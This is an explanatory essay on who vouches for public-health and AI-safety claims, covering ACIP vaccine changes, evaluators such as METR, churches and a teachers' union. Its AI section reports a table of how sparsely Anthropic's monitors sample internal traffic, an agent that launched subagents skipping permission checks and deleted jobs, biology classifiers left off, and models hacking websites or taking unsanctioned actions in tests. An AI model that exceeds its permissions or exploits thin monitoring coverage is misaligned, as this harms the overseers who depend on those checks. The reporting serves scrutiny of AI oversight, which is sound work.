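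In September 2025 the new panel advised against giving children under four the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns, according to Lee (2025), in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*. It also left COVID-19 vaccination to individual choice, and in December it stopped recommending that every newborn get the hepatitis B vaccine. On 5 January 2026, without a vote of the panel, the CDC cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommended vaccinating all children.

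Doctors and states began to write their own vaccine schedules. The American Academy of Pediatrics broke with the CDC on COVID-19 vaccination for small children in August 2025, and in January 2026 it published a full childhood schedule that kept the vaccines the CDC had dropped from its routine list. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint advice. Thirty states had announced by 11 August 2026 that they no longer relied on the CDC alone, according to *An executive order, a confirmed director, and 20 straight months of measles* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

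The rival advisers have interests too. Kennedy has pointed out that vaccine makers donate to the academy. Disclosed donations are a smaller problem than hidden ones, but they are a reason to look for checks by people who do not receive them. CIDRAP runs one such check, the Vaccine Integrity Project, which publishes its search methods so others can see how it reached its conclusions. But CIDRAP is also a party to the argument, as is the Infectious Diseases Society of America, which publishes IDSA Reporter and is suing the government over the changes.

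The most important ruling came in that lawsuit on 16 March 2026, when Judge Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, found that Kennedy had broken the law requiring advisory committees to be balanced and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving, set aside the new panel's votes, and blocked the January cut to the childhood schedule. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the government appealed only the block on the appointees. At the hearing on 6 October, some of the appeal judges doubted that this block had a sound legal basis. The chief judge, David Barron, said it was hard to know "precisely what harm this relief was designed to address".

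The ruling restored the old recommendations but left the country without a working committee. ACIP had cancelled two meetings by October and was likely to cancel a third. The government argued that it could not fill the seats because the courts might block any new member. In September, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reported that the Food and Drug Administration had approved a new flu vaccine that had done well in trials in older adults, but the CDC had no process running to advise on its use. Rochelle Walensky, who directed the CDC from 2021 to 2023, told a conference of infectious disease doctors that the committee also could not consider an extra early measles dose for babies during the current outbreak.

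Families who can find a paediatrician and pay for a vaccine can follow the academy's schedule, but those who depend on Vaccines for Children need a federal decision. Low-income children have therefore lost most directly (CIDRAP, *CDC inaction delays COVID shots for low-income children*). The change of committee cannot have started the measles outbreaks, which had already begun in January 2025, before Kennedy took office. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the medical societies' own recommendations "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one", because the societies lack the resources to replace ACIP.

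Meanwhile the government kept making changes that did not need the committee's vote. A new charter in June narrowed ACIP's role in recommending vaccines and told it to look at other ways of preventing disease. On 10 August President Trump signed an executive order that recommended fewer childhood vaccines and, as Wakefield had proposed in 1998, splitting MMR into three injections. CIDRAP points out that the order is not a law and that nobody makes or is licensed to sell the separate vaccines in the United States. Eleven days later HHS (2026), Kennedy's department, asked for public comment on its vaccine categories. Bettelheim (2026), in *RFK Jr. broaches new categories for childhood vaccines*, noted that new categories could affect which vaccines insurers must cover in full.

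In October the department proposed paying doctors to file reports to VAERS, the public register of illnesses after vaccination, according to CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*. Payment might reduce under-reporting, but it would also raise the number of reports even if vaccines were no more dangerous than before.

Kennedy had said the clean sweep would restore confidence. But in polls by KFF, a health research organisation, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the CDC for information about vaccines fell from 63 percent in September 2023 to 50 percent in September 2025 and 47 percent in January 2026. Some of the first drop may have come before the sweep in June 2025, so the polls cannot show how much of the decline the new committee caused. The later drop was partly among Democrats, who used to trust the agency most.

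If the CDC's advice now depends less on evidence, people should rely on it less, so a fall in trust is not obviously bad. Demetre Daskalakis, who ran the agency's immunisation centre until he resigned in August 2025, advises doctors to check what it publishes against other sources. The danger is that people transfer their distrust of the agency to the vaccines, as Filipinos did after Dengvaxia. Most Americans still trust their own doctor about vaccines, but many doctors used to take their advice from ACIP.

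### What an outsider could have noticed

In Abbottabad, health workers could see signs that something was wrong, though most parents could not. Hepatitis B vaccine takes three doses, with the second due a month after the first. *The Guardian* reported that Afridi's team gave the first dose in a poor district, then moved to a rich suburb when the second was due. A team that cared about hepatitis would have finished the course, and would have been unlikely to favour a wealthy area. The campaign was also outside the official programme, so one call to the city's health office would have shown that nobody there had authorised it. These signs would not have revealed the CIA's involvement, since a muddled charity might have behaved the same way, but the call would have stopped the team in either case.

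In May 1998, two months after publishing Wakefield's paper, *The Lancet* printed a letter from Andrew Rouse, a public health doctor who had come across material from Barr's law firm and asked whether litigation might have biased the sample. Wakefield replied that there was no conflict of interest, but acknowledged that he had agreed to assess a small number of the children for the Legal Aid Board. The essential fact was therefore in print almost six years before Deer's exposure, but the journal's editors did not pursue it. Even a parent who never saw the letter could have noticed that Wakefield's advice to the press went further than his paper, which was based on 12 children and did not claim proof.

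Kennedy replaced the committee openly and called it reform, so outsiders had to judge whether it was capture instead. A reformer worried about conflicts of interest would normally name the members who had them, remove those members and fill their seats through the usual vetting. Kennedy dismissed everyone at once and announced the first eight replacements two days later. Outsiders could also compare the new panel's verdicts with its members' past statements to see whether the verdicts had been settled in advance, as the Sharia council's was in Kano. That evidence was mixed at first, because in September 2025 the panel postponed its hepatitis B vote, but in December the panel voted as expected.

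Two other clues were available almost from the start. Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose support Kennedy needed for confirmation, had told the Senate in February 2025 that Kennedy would maintain the committee's recommendations without changes. When the department announced the dismissals, it cited conflicts of interest but also gave another reason, that the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028.

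## Experts and official bodies that vouch for AI safety claims

For about sixty years, American doctors could get vaccine advice from one committee, and they knew how it reached its recommendations. No such committee has ever existed for AI safeguards. Developers test their own safeguards, and a few non-profits, consultancies and government laboratories examine whatever the developers let them see.

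### One safeguard, from the laboratory to the news

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses its own AI agents for much of its research and engineering. A model that turned against Anthropic could plant flaws in the company's code or corrupt the training of the next model. Anthropic argues that this risk is low, partly because its monitoring would probably catch such a model. Readers can trace this claim about monitoring step by step from the company's own systems to the public.

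Anthropic uses two automated monitors, themselves Claude models, to read records of what other models do. One reads only what a model writes, including its reasoning, and the other also sees the model's instructions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a guide to the 186-page document on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists how much they read. The last column of the table, calculated from those figures, shows how many bad records there would have to be before a monitor picking records at random was more likely than not to read one of them.

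| Internal traffic | Monitor sees | Share it reads | Bad records for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by agents in common set-ups | Output only | All | 1 |
| Other reasoning that involves tools | Output only | 5% | 14 |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Instructions and output | 25% | 3 |
| Other internal traffic that involves tools | Instructions and output | 0.2% | 347 |
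| Everything else | Instructions and output | About 0.02% | About 3,500 |

If a model misbehaved 100 times in the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent, there would be about an 18 percent chance that the monitor would review even one instance, and it would then have to recognise the misbehaviour. According to the blog, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in that traffic. Monitoring covers ordinary agent work much better, and researchers read about 50 suspicious records a week themselves.

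The monitors can read only what the company logs. One Anthropic employee, whose AI use was not logged, gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to launch other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. The company believes the agent made a mistake, but it has no logs to check.

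A safeguard against biological weapons failed in a similar way. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests about biology. From May 2025 to April 2026, they were off for all the outside contractors who give feedback on the models' answers, roughly 50,000 people whom only the contracting firms had vetted. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the log of suspicious requests, so the failure went unnoticed. The contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. Anthropic had another Claude model search the transcripts it had kept, and the search flagged 62 that were not part of deliberate testing. The company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. But for eleven months, Anthropic and anyone else who vouched for the classifiers were partly wrong.

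Developers publish their results in system cards when they release a new model, and some also publish longer risk reports. Anthropic's August 2026 report is unusually detailed. The public version omits the specific ways to disable the monitoring, to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. This is sensible, but readers have to take the company's word for how serious the weaknesses are. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the company would notice serious trouble. In one of its own evaluations, models had unintended internet access and hacked real websites three times, and Anthropic found out only from a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, had the power to request an external review of the report but had not used it.

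A staff member of METR, the non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks in February and March trying to get around Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR's later review of the report's section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Goldman would accept this as a real second opinion because the reviewers looked for flaws in the reasoning, although they took the facts from Anthropic.

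No American agency had to approve any of this. The White House agreement in September brought voluntary assessments instead of new federal rules, Claims Journal reported. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that attacked real targets in July, but with the model's normal safeguards off. That test indicates what a model might try if the monitoring failed, but not whether the monitoring works.

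News coverage came before the outside reviews. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) appeared on 14 August, the day Anthropic published its report. It repeated the company's own account, including the statement that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though the company did not yet believe it was twice as fast. METR published its first review of the report 67 days later.

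### What private evaluators may see and publish

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, thinks this is far too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as its employees.

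Anthropic promised this in September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR employees have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic may still require them to remove some sensitive findings. In the article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, cautions that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

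OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September. Two months later the company signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise, because the assessors get selected material rather than an employee's access. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also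 cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Publication terms matter as much as access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An engineer's private warning might therefore reach the public only as a note that OpenAI had declined to confirm an unspecified point. That is still better than silence, because readers can see how often OpenAI refuses.

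METR has contradicted Anthropic in public at least twice. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the argument did not adequately support this conclusion because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and the survey summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of any public report of such automation. Few intermediaries tell the public that a claim is probably true but that the reasons given for it are poor.

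The second dispute concerned the speed-up that Benzinga had reported. The version of the August report that METR read was worded less confidently than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models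 had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help rival developers go faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is honest, but the public still cannot check the verdict and has to rely more on METR's independence.

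Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI non-profits, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It financed a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that gave METR $10 million. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end the arrangement at any time.

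Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison between METR and a bank regulator a "malicious lie", since an evaluator controlled by Anthropic would not have published that the company's evidence was inadequate. But in both disputes METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low or very low. An honest evaluator would do so if the risk was low, but a friendly one might do so even if the risk was somewhat higher, so the record does not yet show which kind METR is. A harder test of METR's independence would come if it concluded that Anthropic should hold back a model the company wanted to use.

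Commercial evaluators raise the problem of money more directly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. One of its evaluators is Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. A consultancy with that much at stake in a partnership has a lot to lose by displeasing its partner. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

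### Government laboratories and expert panels

The UK AI Security Institute is financially the most independent of the bodies that test models, because British taxpayers fund it. However, it has relied on developers' agreement for early access to their models, so a developer that disliked its findings could become less helpful. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" mainly because of the institute's report on what Mythos 5 had done on the live internet, although the company thought its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

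The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business. It too has worked by voluntary agreement with developers. Its best-known unfavorable finding, reported in September 2025, was that agents running on the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were on average 12 times more likely than American models to follow malicious instructions. The finding may well be right, but it also suits the department's interest in promoting American business. A CAISI report that embarrassed a large American developer would be stronger evidence of its independence.

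The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, about 30 countries nominate advisers to it, and the British government provides its staff. Its writers review published research and do not test models, so developers cannot hinder them by withholding access. They are well placed to vouch for broad claims about danger, such as that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use. That finding is a reason to doubt any developer who relies only on tests before release. But the writers cannot tell whether a particular company's classifiers were switched on last month.

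### Auditors under European and state law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice from 2025 explains how to comply. Companies that sign it commit to using independent outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. The developer chooses the evaluator. The Act also uses notified bodies, which are certifiers that a national authority approves and the manufacturer pays. They certify products such as certain biometric systems and medical devices that contain AI, so their certificates do not cover a chatbot's safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

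California's law on the largest AI developers, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments. It does not require an audit, and a developer may report that outside evaluators took no part. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Lupia and McCubbins thought this kind of penalty for lying would make a stranger believable. The fine is small for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, although the damage to its reputation from being caught might be far greater.

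An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. An accountant can refuse to sign a balance sheet because everyone agrees on what one should contain. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face hack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. She says that companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could verify or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes to fill part of this gap by having developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify in public reports. Apollo's four claims at OpenAI are an early trial of this approach. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence, so that outsiders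 can debate the standards as well as the verdicts.

### What labels and warnings do to trust

Most people will never read an evaluator's report, and might at best see a certificate or a warning. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about asking chatbots health questions, which 32 percent of American adults had done in the past year. They randomly assigned 500 people to five groups. One group saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The other four read a series of cards about either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how the technology produces errors. Everyone then went through the same five scripted conversations with a chatbot, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

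The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations compared with the usual line. If trust follows a bell curve, a random person who read the cards would trust the chatbot less than a random person who didn't about 62 percent of the time. Health-specific cards lowered trust further. The cards lowered trust most among people who understood the technology least, who were also the most trusting when they saw only the usual line. The cards therefore seem to have made trust better calibrated.

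But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence rose among people who knew more about AI and fell among those who don't much enjoy analytical thinking. People still preferred a chatbot to a web search for emotional companionship, whatever they had read. The researchers did not measure whether people got better at judging the chatbot's answers, and they tested knowledge of AI with only two questions. Zhou and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers, which found that frightening messages work better when they also tell people what to do, but a person who reads that an AI agent might escape its developer's control can do very little about it.

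Zhou and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which labels of trustworthiness increased people's trust in AI systems, acceptance of them and intention to use them. Certificates also made people trust a system more before they had tried it, and made them less vigilant. The size of the effect depended on how much people knew about AI and on what happened when they used the system. So people who use a chatbot that keeps getting facts wrong may realise that its label is undeserved, though these studies are not direct evidence that they would.

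Users could not learn from experience whether a label promising protection against biological weapons was accurate. Some 50,000 contractors used Claude while its biology classifiers were off, and an ordinary user would have had no reason to suspect it. If a certificate makes people less careful and daily use cannot correct their mistake, an undeserved certificate does more harm than none. Many developers do not even describe the risks of their models. Only 17.4 percent of the model cards on Hugging Face, which are short descriptions of the models it hosts, had anything in the section on bias, risks and limitations.

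### Safetywashing

"Safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing, means using the language of safety to sell a product or company without making it much safer. One suspicion is that companies deliver less than they promise. Altman pledged employee-level access, but OpenAI gave four groups selected access and presented this as fulfilling the White House agreement without mentioning the pledge, as Mowshowitz points out. Another suspicion is that the tests make a company's models look safer than they are. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether models do well on alignment tests because they are better behaved or because training taught them to beat the tests. Gyges calls the arrangement with METR a "fig leaf".

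Some people also suspect that alarm is a form of advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. In September, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former "AI czar", made a political version of the charge. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the new demands for reform, was "orchestrated". That accusation needs evidence of coordination beyond the fact that the resignation suited the company.

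Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not deny that safety brings commercial benefits, and he argues that it should. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies compete to look responsible. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

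Outsiders need to be able to tell real safety practices from imitations, because otherwise companies would compete on appearances. Acts that go against a company's own interests are the best evidence outsiders have. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 off general release because of its hacking ability, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it did not have to, though his view depends on Anthropic not leaving out the worst. Restraint can also have a commercial motive. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may be keeping an even stronger model for internal use partly because it worries that releasing it would help competitors.

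### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

In September 2026 Amodei called for evaluators inside every leading AI company, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of development together, and for coordination with China. On 30 November he published an outline of a law that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without human control. These might include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he thinks is infeasible and likely to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

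Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. A law would resolve this complaint, one of Gyges's main ones, because Anthropic could not ask its evaluators to leave either. The other complaints would remain unless the law also specified who chooses the evaluators and who pays them.

Sacks first responded to the September essay by arguing that companies afraid of their own technology do not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He also argued that product liability should discipline AI developers, instead of government approval of models. Europe has already chosen liability, and its strict rules are due to start on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Axios reported on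 2 December that when Amodei published his outline, Sacks called it "regulatory capture". The phrase normally means that an industry has taken control of its regulator, but here it means that large companies want rules that would keep smaller ones out.

Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the possibility that the companies want to cement their position and block competitors. Carney's *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) argues that the industry does not need to capture rules that it created. Karpf comes from the opposite political direction to Sacks and fears too little government rather than too much. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and doubts that the industry should police itself. Terry's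 *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

The charge of regulatory capture is plausible because compliance costs are largely fixed. A $50 million assessment would take half the annual income of a developer earning $100 million, but only 0.05% of the income of one earning $100 billion. The remedy is to exempt small companies, as California's law does by applying its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Whether a federal law would entrench the leaders therefore depends mostly on its thresholds, which Congress could set without taking Anthropic's advice. The effect of a speed limit is harder to judge because it would hold back the leading company but could also keep the others behind it.

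A reasonable answer to Sacks's dare is that a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so even a sincere company may want a rule that binds everyone. Liability is a better idea than his critics may admit, because it punishes false assurances and does not depend on an evaluator's goodwill. But it takes effect after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Amodei warns about.

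The UK institute found that models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Although the test conditions were unusual, this is better evidence of whether the danger is real than the word of Anthropic or Sacks. Anthropic might gain from regulation whether or not its models are dangerous, so its call for regulation is weak evidence that they are. Sacks invests in technology companies and has interests too, but neither side's motives can settle the question.

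## Churches, unions and campaign groups as intermediaries on AI

The UK institute published a full count of how often models misbehaved in its test, but almost nobody outside the field will read it. Catholics may instead hear about AI from their bishop, teachers at a union workshop, and voters from a campaign advertisement. Few bishops, unions or campaign groups have tested a model, but they can still be worth listening to if they choose carefully whose tests to believe. Coady's hospital took this kind of care when it adopted another body's verdict only after checking that body's record.

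Listeners seldom see how an intermediary made that choice, but they can often find out who funds it. Money from an AI company is a reason to look for evidence of independence that is hard to fake, such as a public act the company would have preferred to prevent. The money alone does not prove that the company has captured the intermediary, just as drug companies' money did not prove the cancer reports wrong.

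### The Pope's encyclical

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Catholic teaching about protecting human beings in the age of AI. Associated Press' *‘Love My Woke Pope’* (2026) describes it as a call for robust regulation, in which Leo urged the world to "disarm" AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares it to what Pope Francis did for climate change a decade earlier.

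Pope Leo's authority on AI is moral. The Church brings "a wisdom concerning the human", in words reported by the US bishops' conference (USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). A Catholic might reasonably rely on the Pope about what machines should never replace, but he has no special way of knowing whether a company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model.

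The Church learns about AI partly from the industry. For nearly ten years church leaders have met executives from companies such as Google and LinkedIn in a series of talks called the Minerva Dialogues. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch in the Vatican. These contacts can be defended on the grounds that a church that refused to meet developers would understand less about what they are building, and an invitation to speak is very different from a payment. But Anthropic itself asks for more regulation, so the Pope's call for it did not conflict with the company's position. A papal statement that Anthropic disliked would be better evidence that these contacts have not softened the Church's judgement.

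A year earlier, in May 2025, two American evangelical leaders, the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, had made a more specific claim about AI's dangers. They wrote to President Trump in favour of AI that helps to cure diseases and against autonomous machines smarter than people that nobody knows how to control. They had to rely on others for evidence of that danger.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the encyclical changed what Catholics believe about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,848 American Catholics in the week after its release and found that 78 percent viewed Leo favourably, down from 84 percent the previous summer. In an Economist/YouGov poll from the same week, reported by OSV News, his net favourability was 37 points, the highest of any public figure included. These ratings of Leo suggest that many people would listen to him on AI, but they don't show that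 people learned anything from the encyclical.

Many Catholics probably agreed with Leo before his encyclical. ACS Technologies surveyed Catholics on AI in March, two months before it was published, and Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) reports that many thought AI should serve people without replacing them. ACS sells church management software, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that Catholics welcome AI as a tool for ministry. Still, because many respondents held this view before the encyclical, a poll that found Catholics agreeing with Leo in June would not show that he had persuaded them.

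Leo's letter also drew attention to AI among people who had no particular reason to follow a pope. An Instagram account with over 3 million followers captioned its video "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)". Some of the pope's non-Catholic admirers presumably agreed with the message before they admired him, just as Dutch congregations choose elders who already share their views. Three months later, the encyclical was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers (McLellan, 2026, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*).

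### A teachers' union and the companies that fund its academy

The American Federation of Teachers, a union with 1.875 million members, has much more direct ties to AI companies. In July 2025 it announced a $23 million National Academy for AI Instruction. According to CBS News, Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million over five years, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. K-12 Dive reports that the academy aims to train over 400,000 teachers by 2030, about a tenth of the country's total. The budget comes to less than $60 per teacher.

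The union's president, Randi Weingarten, has defended taking the money, saying that the union approached the companies and that nobody else was offering help (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026 she told Education Week (2026) that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum. She is well placed to know, but she also has a lot to lose if the arrangement looks bad. A company may not need to influence the curriculum anyway, because teachers trained on its product are likely to keep using it in class.

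The $23 million is also a small sum for a union this size, about $2.45 a year per member over five years. The AFT could probably have raised that itself, perhaps with a slower start or an unpopular rise in dues, which weakens the argument that it had no other source of money.

In the same interview Weingarten complained that the companies had been slow to accept the academy's "gold standards" for safety, privacy and data security because doing so would mean changing their products. On 9 September Microsoft became the first to agree, after what AFT described as months of intense negotiations. Weingarten announced a "National AI Safety & Privacy Standard" with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Michael Mulgrew, who leads the New York City teachers' union. Common Dreams reports that the deal contains ten protections, including a promise not to train AI models on student or teacher data except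 for narrow safety and security purposes.

It is less clear how many schools the standard protects. Fortune (2026) reports that it becomes legally enforceable once a district writes it into its agreement with Microsoft, and Education Week (2026) reports that it applies to existing contracts from 1 November. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) is the harshest account. It says that districts get the protections only on request, that the agreement expires after two years, and that no teachers voted on the deal or gave their views beforehand. It also says that the definitions leave out general-purpose products, which it takes to include Microsoft 365, Copilot and Teams, the ones schools use every day.

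The site is a socialist publication that objects to union leaders working with companies at all. It would probably have condemned any deal, so its condemnation is weak evidence against this one. Its description of the terms is more useful because anyone with the document can check it. If the exclusions are as broad as the site reports, a parent who hears that her child's school has adopted an AI safety standard may be relying on a promise that does not cover the software on the classroom computers.

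In its defence, Microsoft says any school in America can adopt the protections and hold the company to them. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* adds that they reflect principles it has "long championed". This seems at odds with Weingarten's remark that companies were slow to sign because they would have to change their products. Both could be true if Microsoft held these principles before its software met them. Otherwise, either the concessions were smaller than the union suggested or Microsoft's earlier practice was worse than the company implies.

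Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, a charity that campaigns against marketing to children, had a different objection. He said Congress and the states should already have passed rules that attorneys general and families could enforce in court. Without them, he said, the agreement "places an unfair burden on schools". The United States has roughly 13,000 school districts, and many lack a lawyer who could negotiate with Microsoft. Weingarten also blames the lack of laws, and has said companies must take responsibility until some are passed. She and Golin mostly disagree about whether a partial private deal is better than nothing in the meantime. It probably is, unless legislators treat it as a reason to delay further.

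On 9 November the AFT and the New York union also announced a legally binding agreement with Anthropic, which AFT (2026) said would make standards enforceable in thousands of schools. Anthropic had earlier said it was working with the union on "shaping a gold standard". So a company that helps fund the academy also helped shape the rules it would sign. The union can reply that no company will sign a standard it had no part in, and that Anthropic provides only about 2 percent of the money.

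There is decent evidence that AFT is not fully captured by its funders. On 15 September, six days after the Microsoft deal, Weingarten asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for an immediate investigation of the AI industry's "rapid debt-laden expansion" (AFT 2026). The same day she spoke in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, a gathering critical of AI whose other speakers included Senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026) then urged officials to make safety as important as innovation. The letter to Bessent must have displeased the academy's funders, but it concerned members' pensions, which any union would defend, and not classrooms, where the companies' money goes. Telling districts not to buy a funder's product would be stronger evidence of the union's independence.

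For parents, the contracts may matter more than the union's independence. Lupia and McCubbins found that a penalty for lying can make up for doubts about the speaker, and a court that can enforce a promise provides such a penalty. A parent doesn't need to trust Weingarten much if the school can sue Microsoft. This works only for the promises in the contract, which cover data, privacy and the use of AI in class. Zhou and colleagues summarise experiments in which people became less vigilant after seeing certificates. Similarly, a teacher who has heard of the union's AI safety agreement may assume that somebody has checked whether the models are dangerous.

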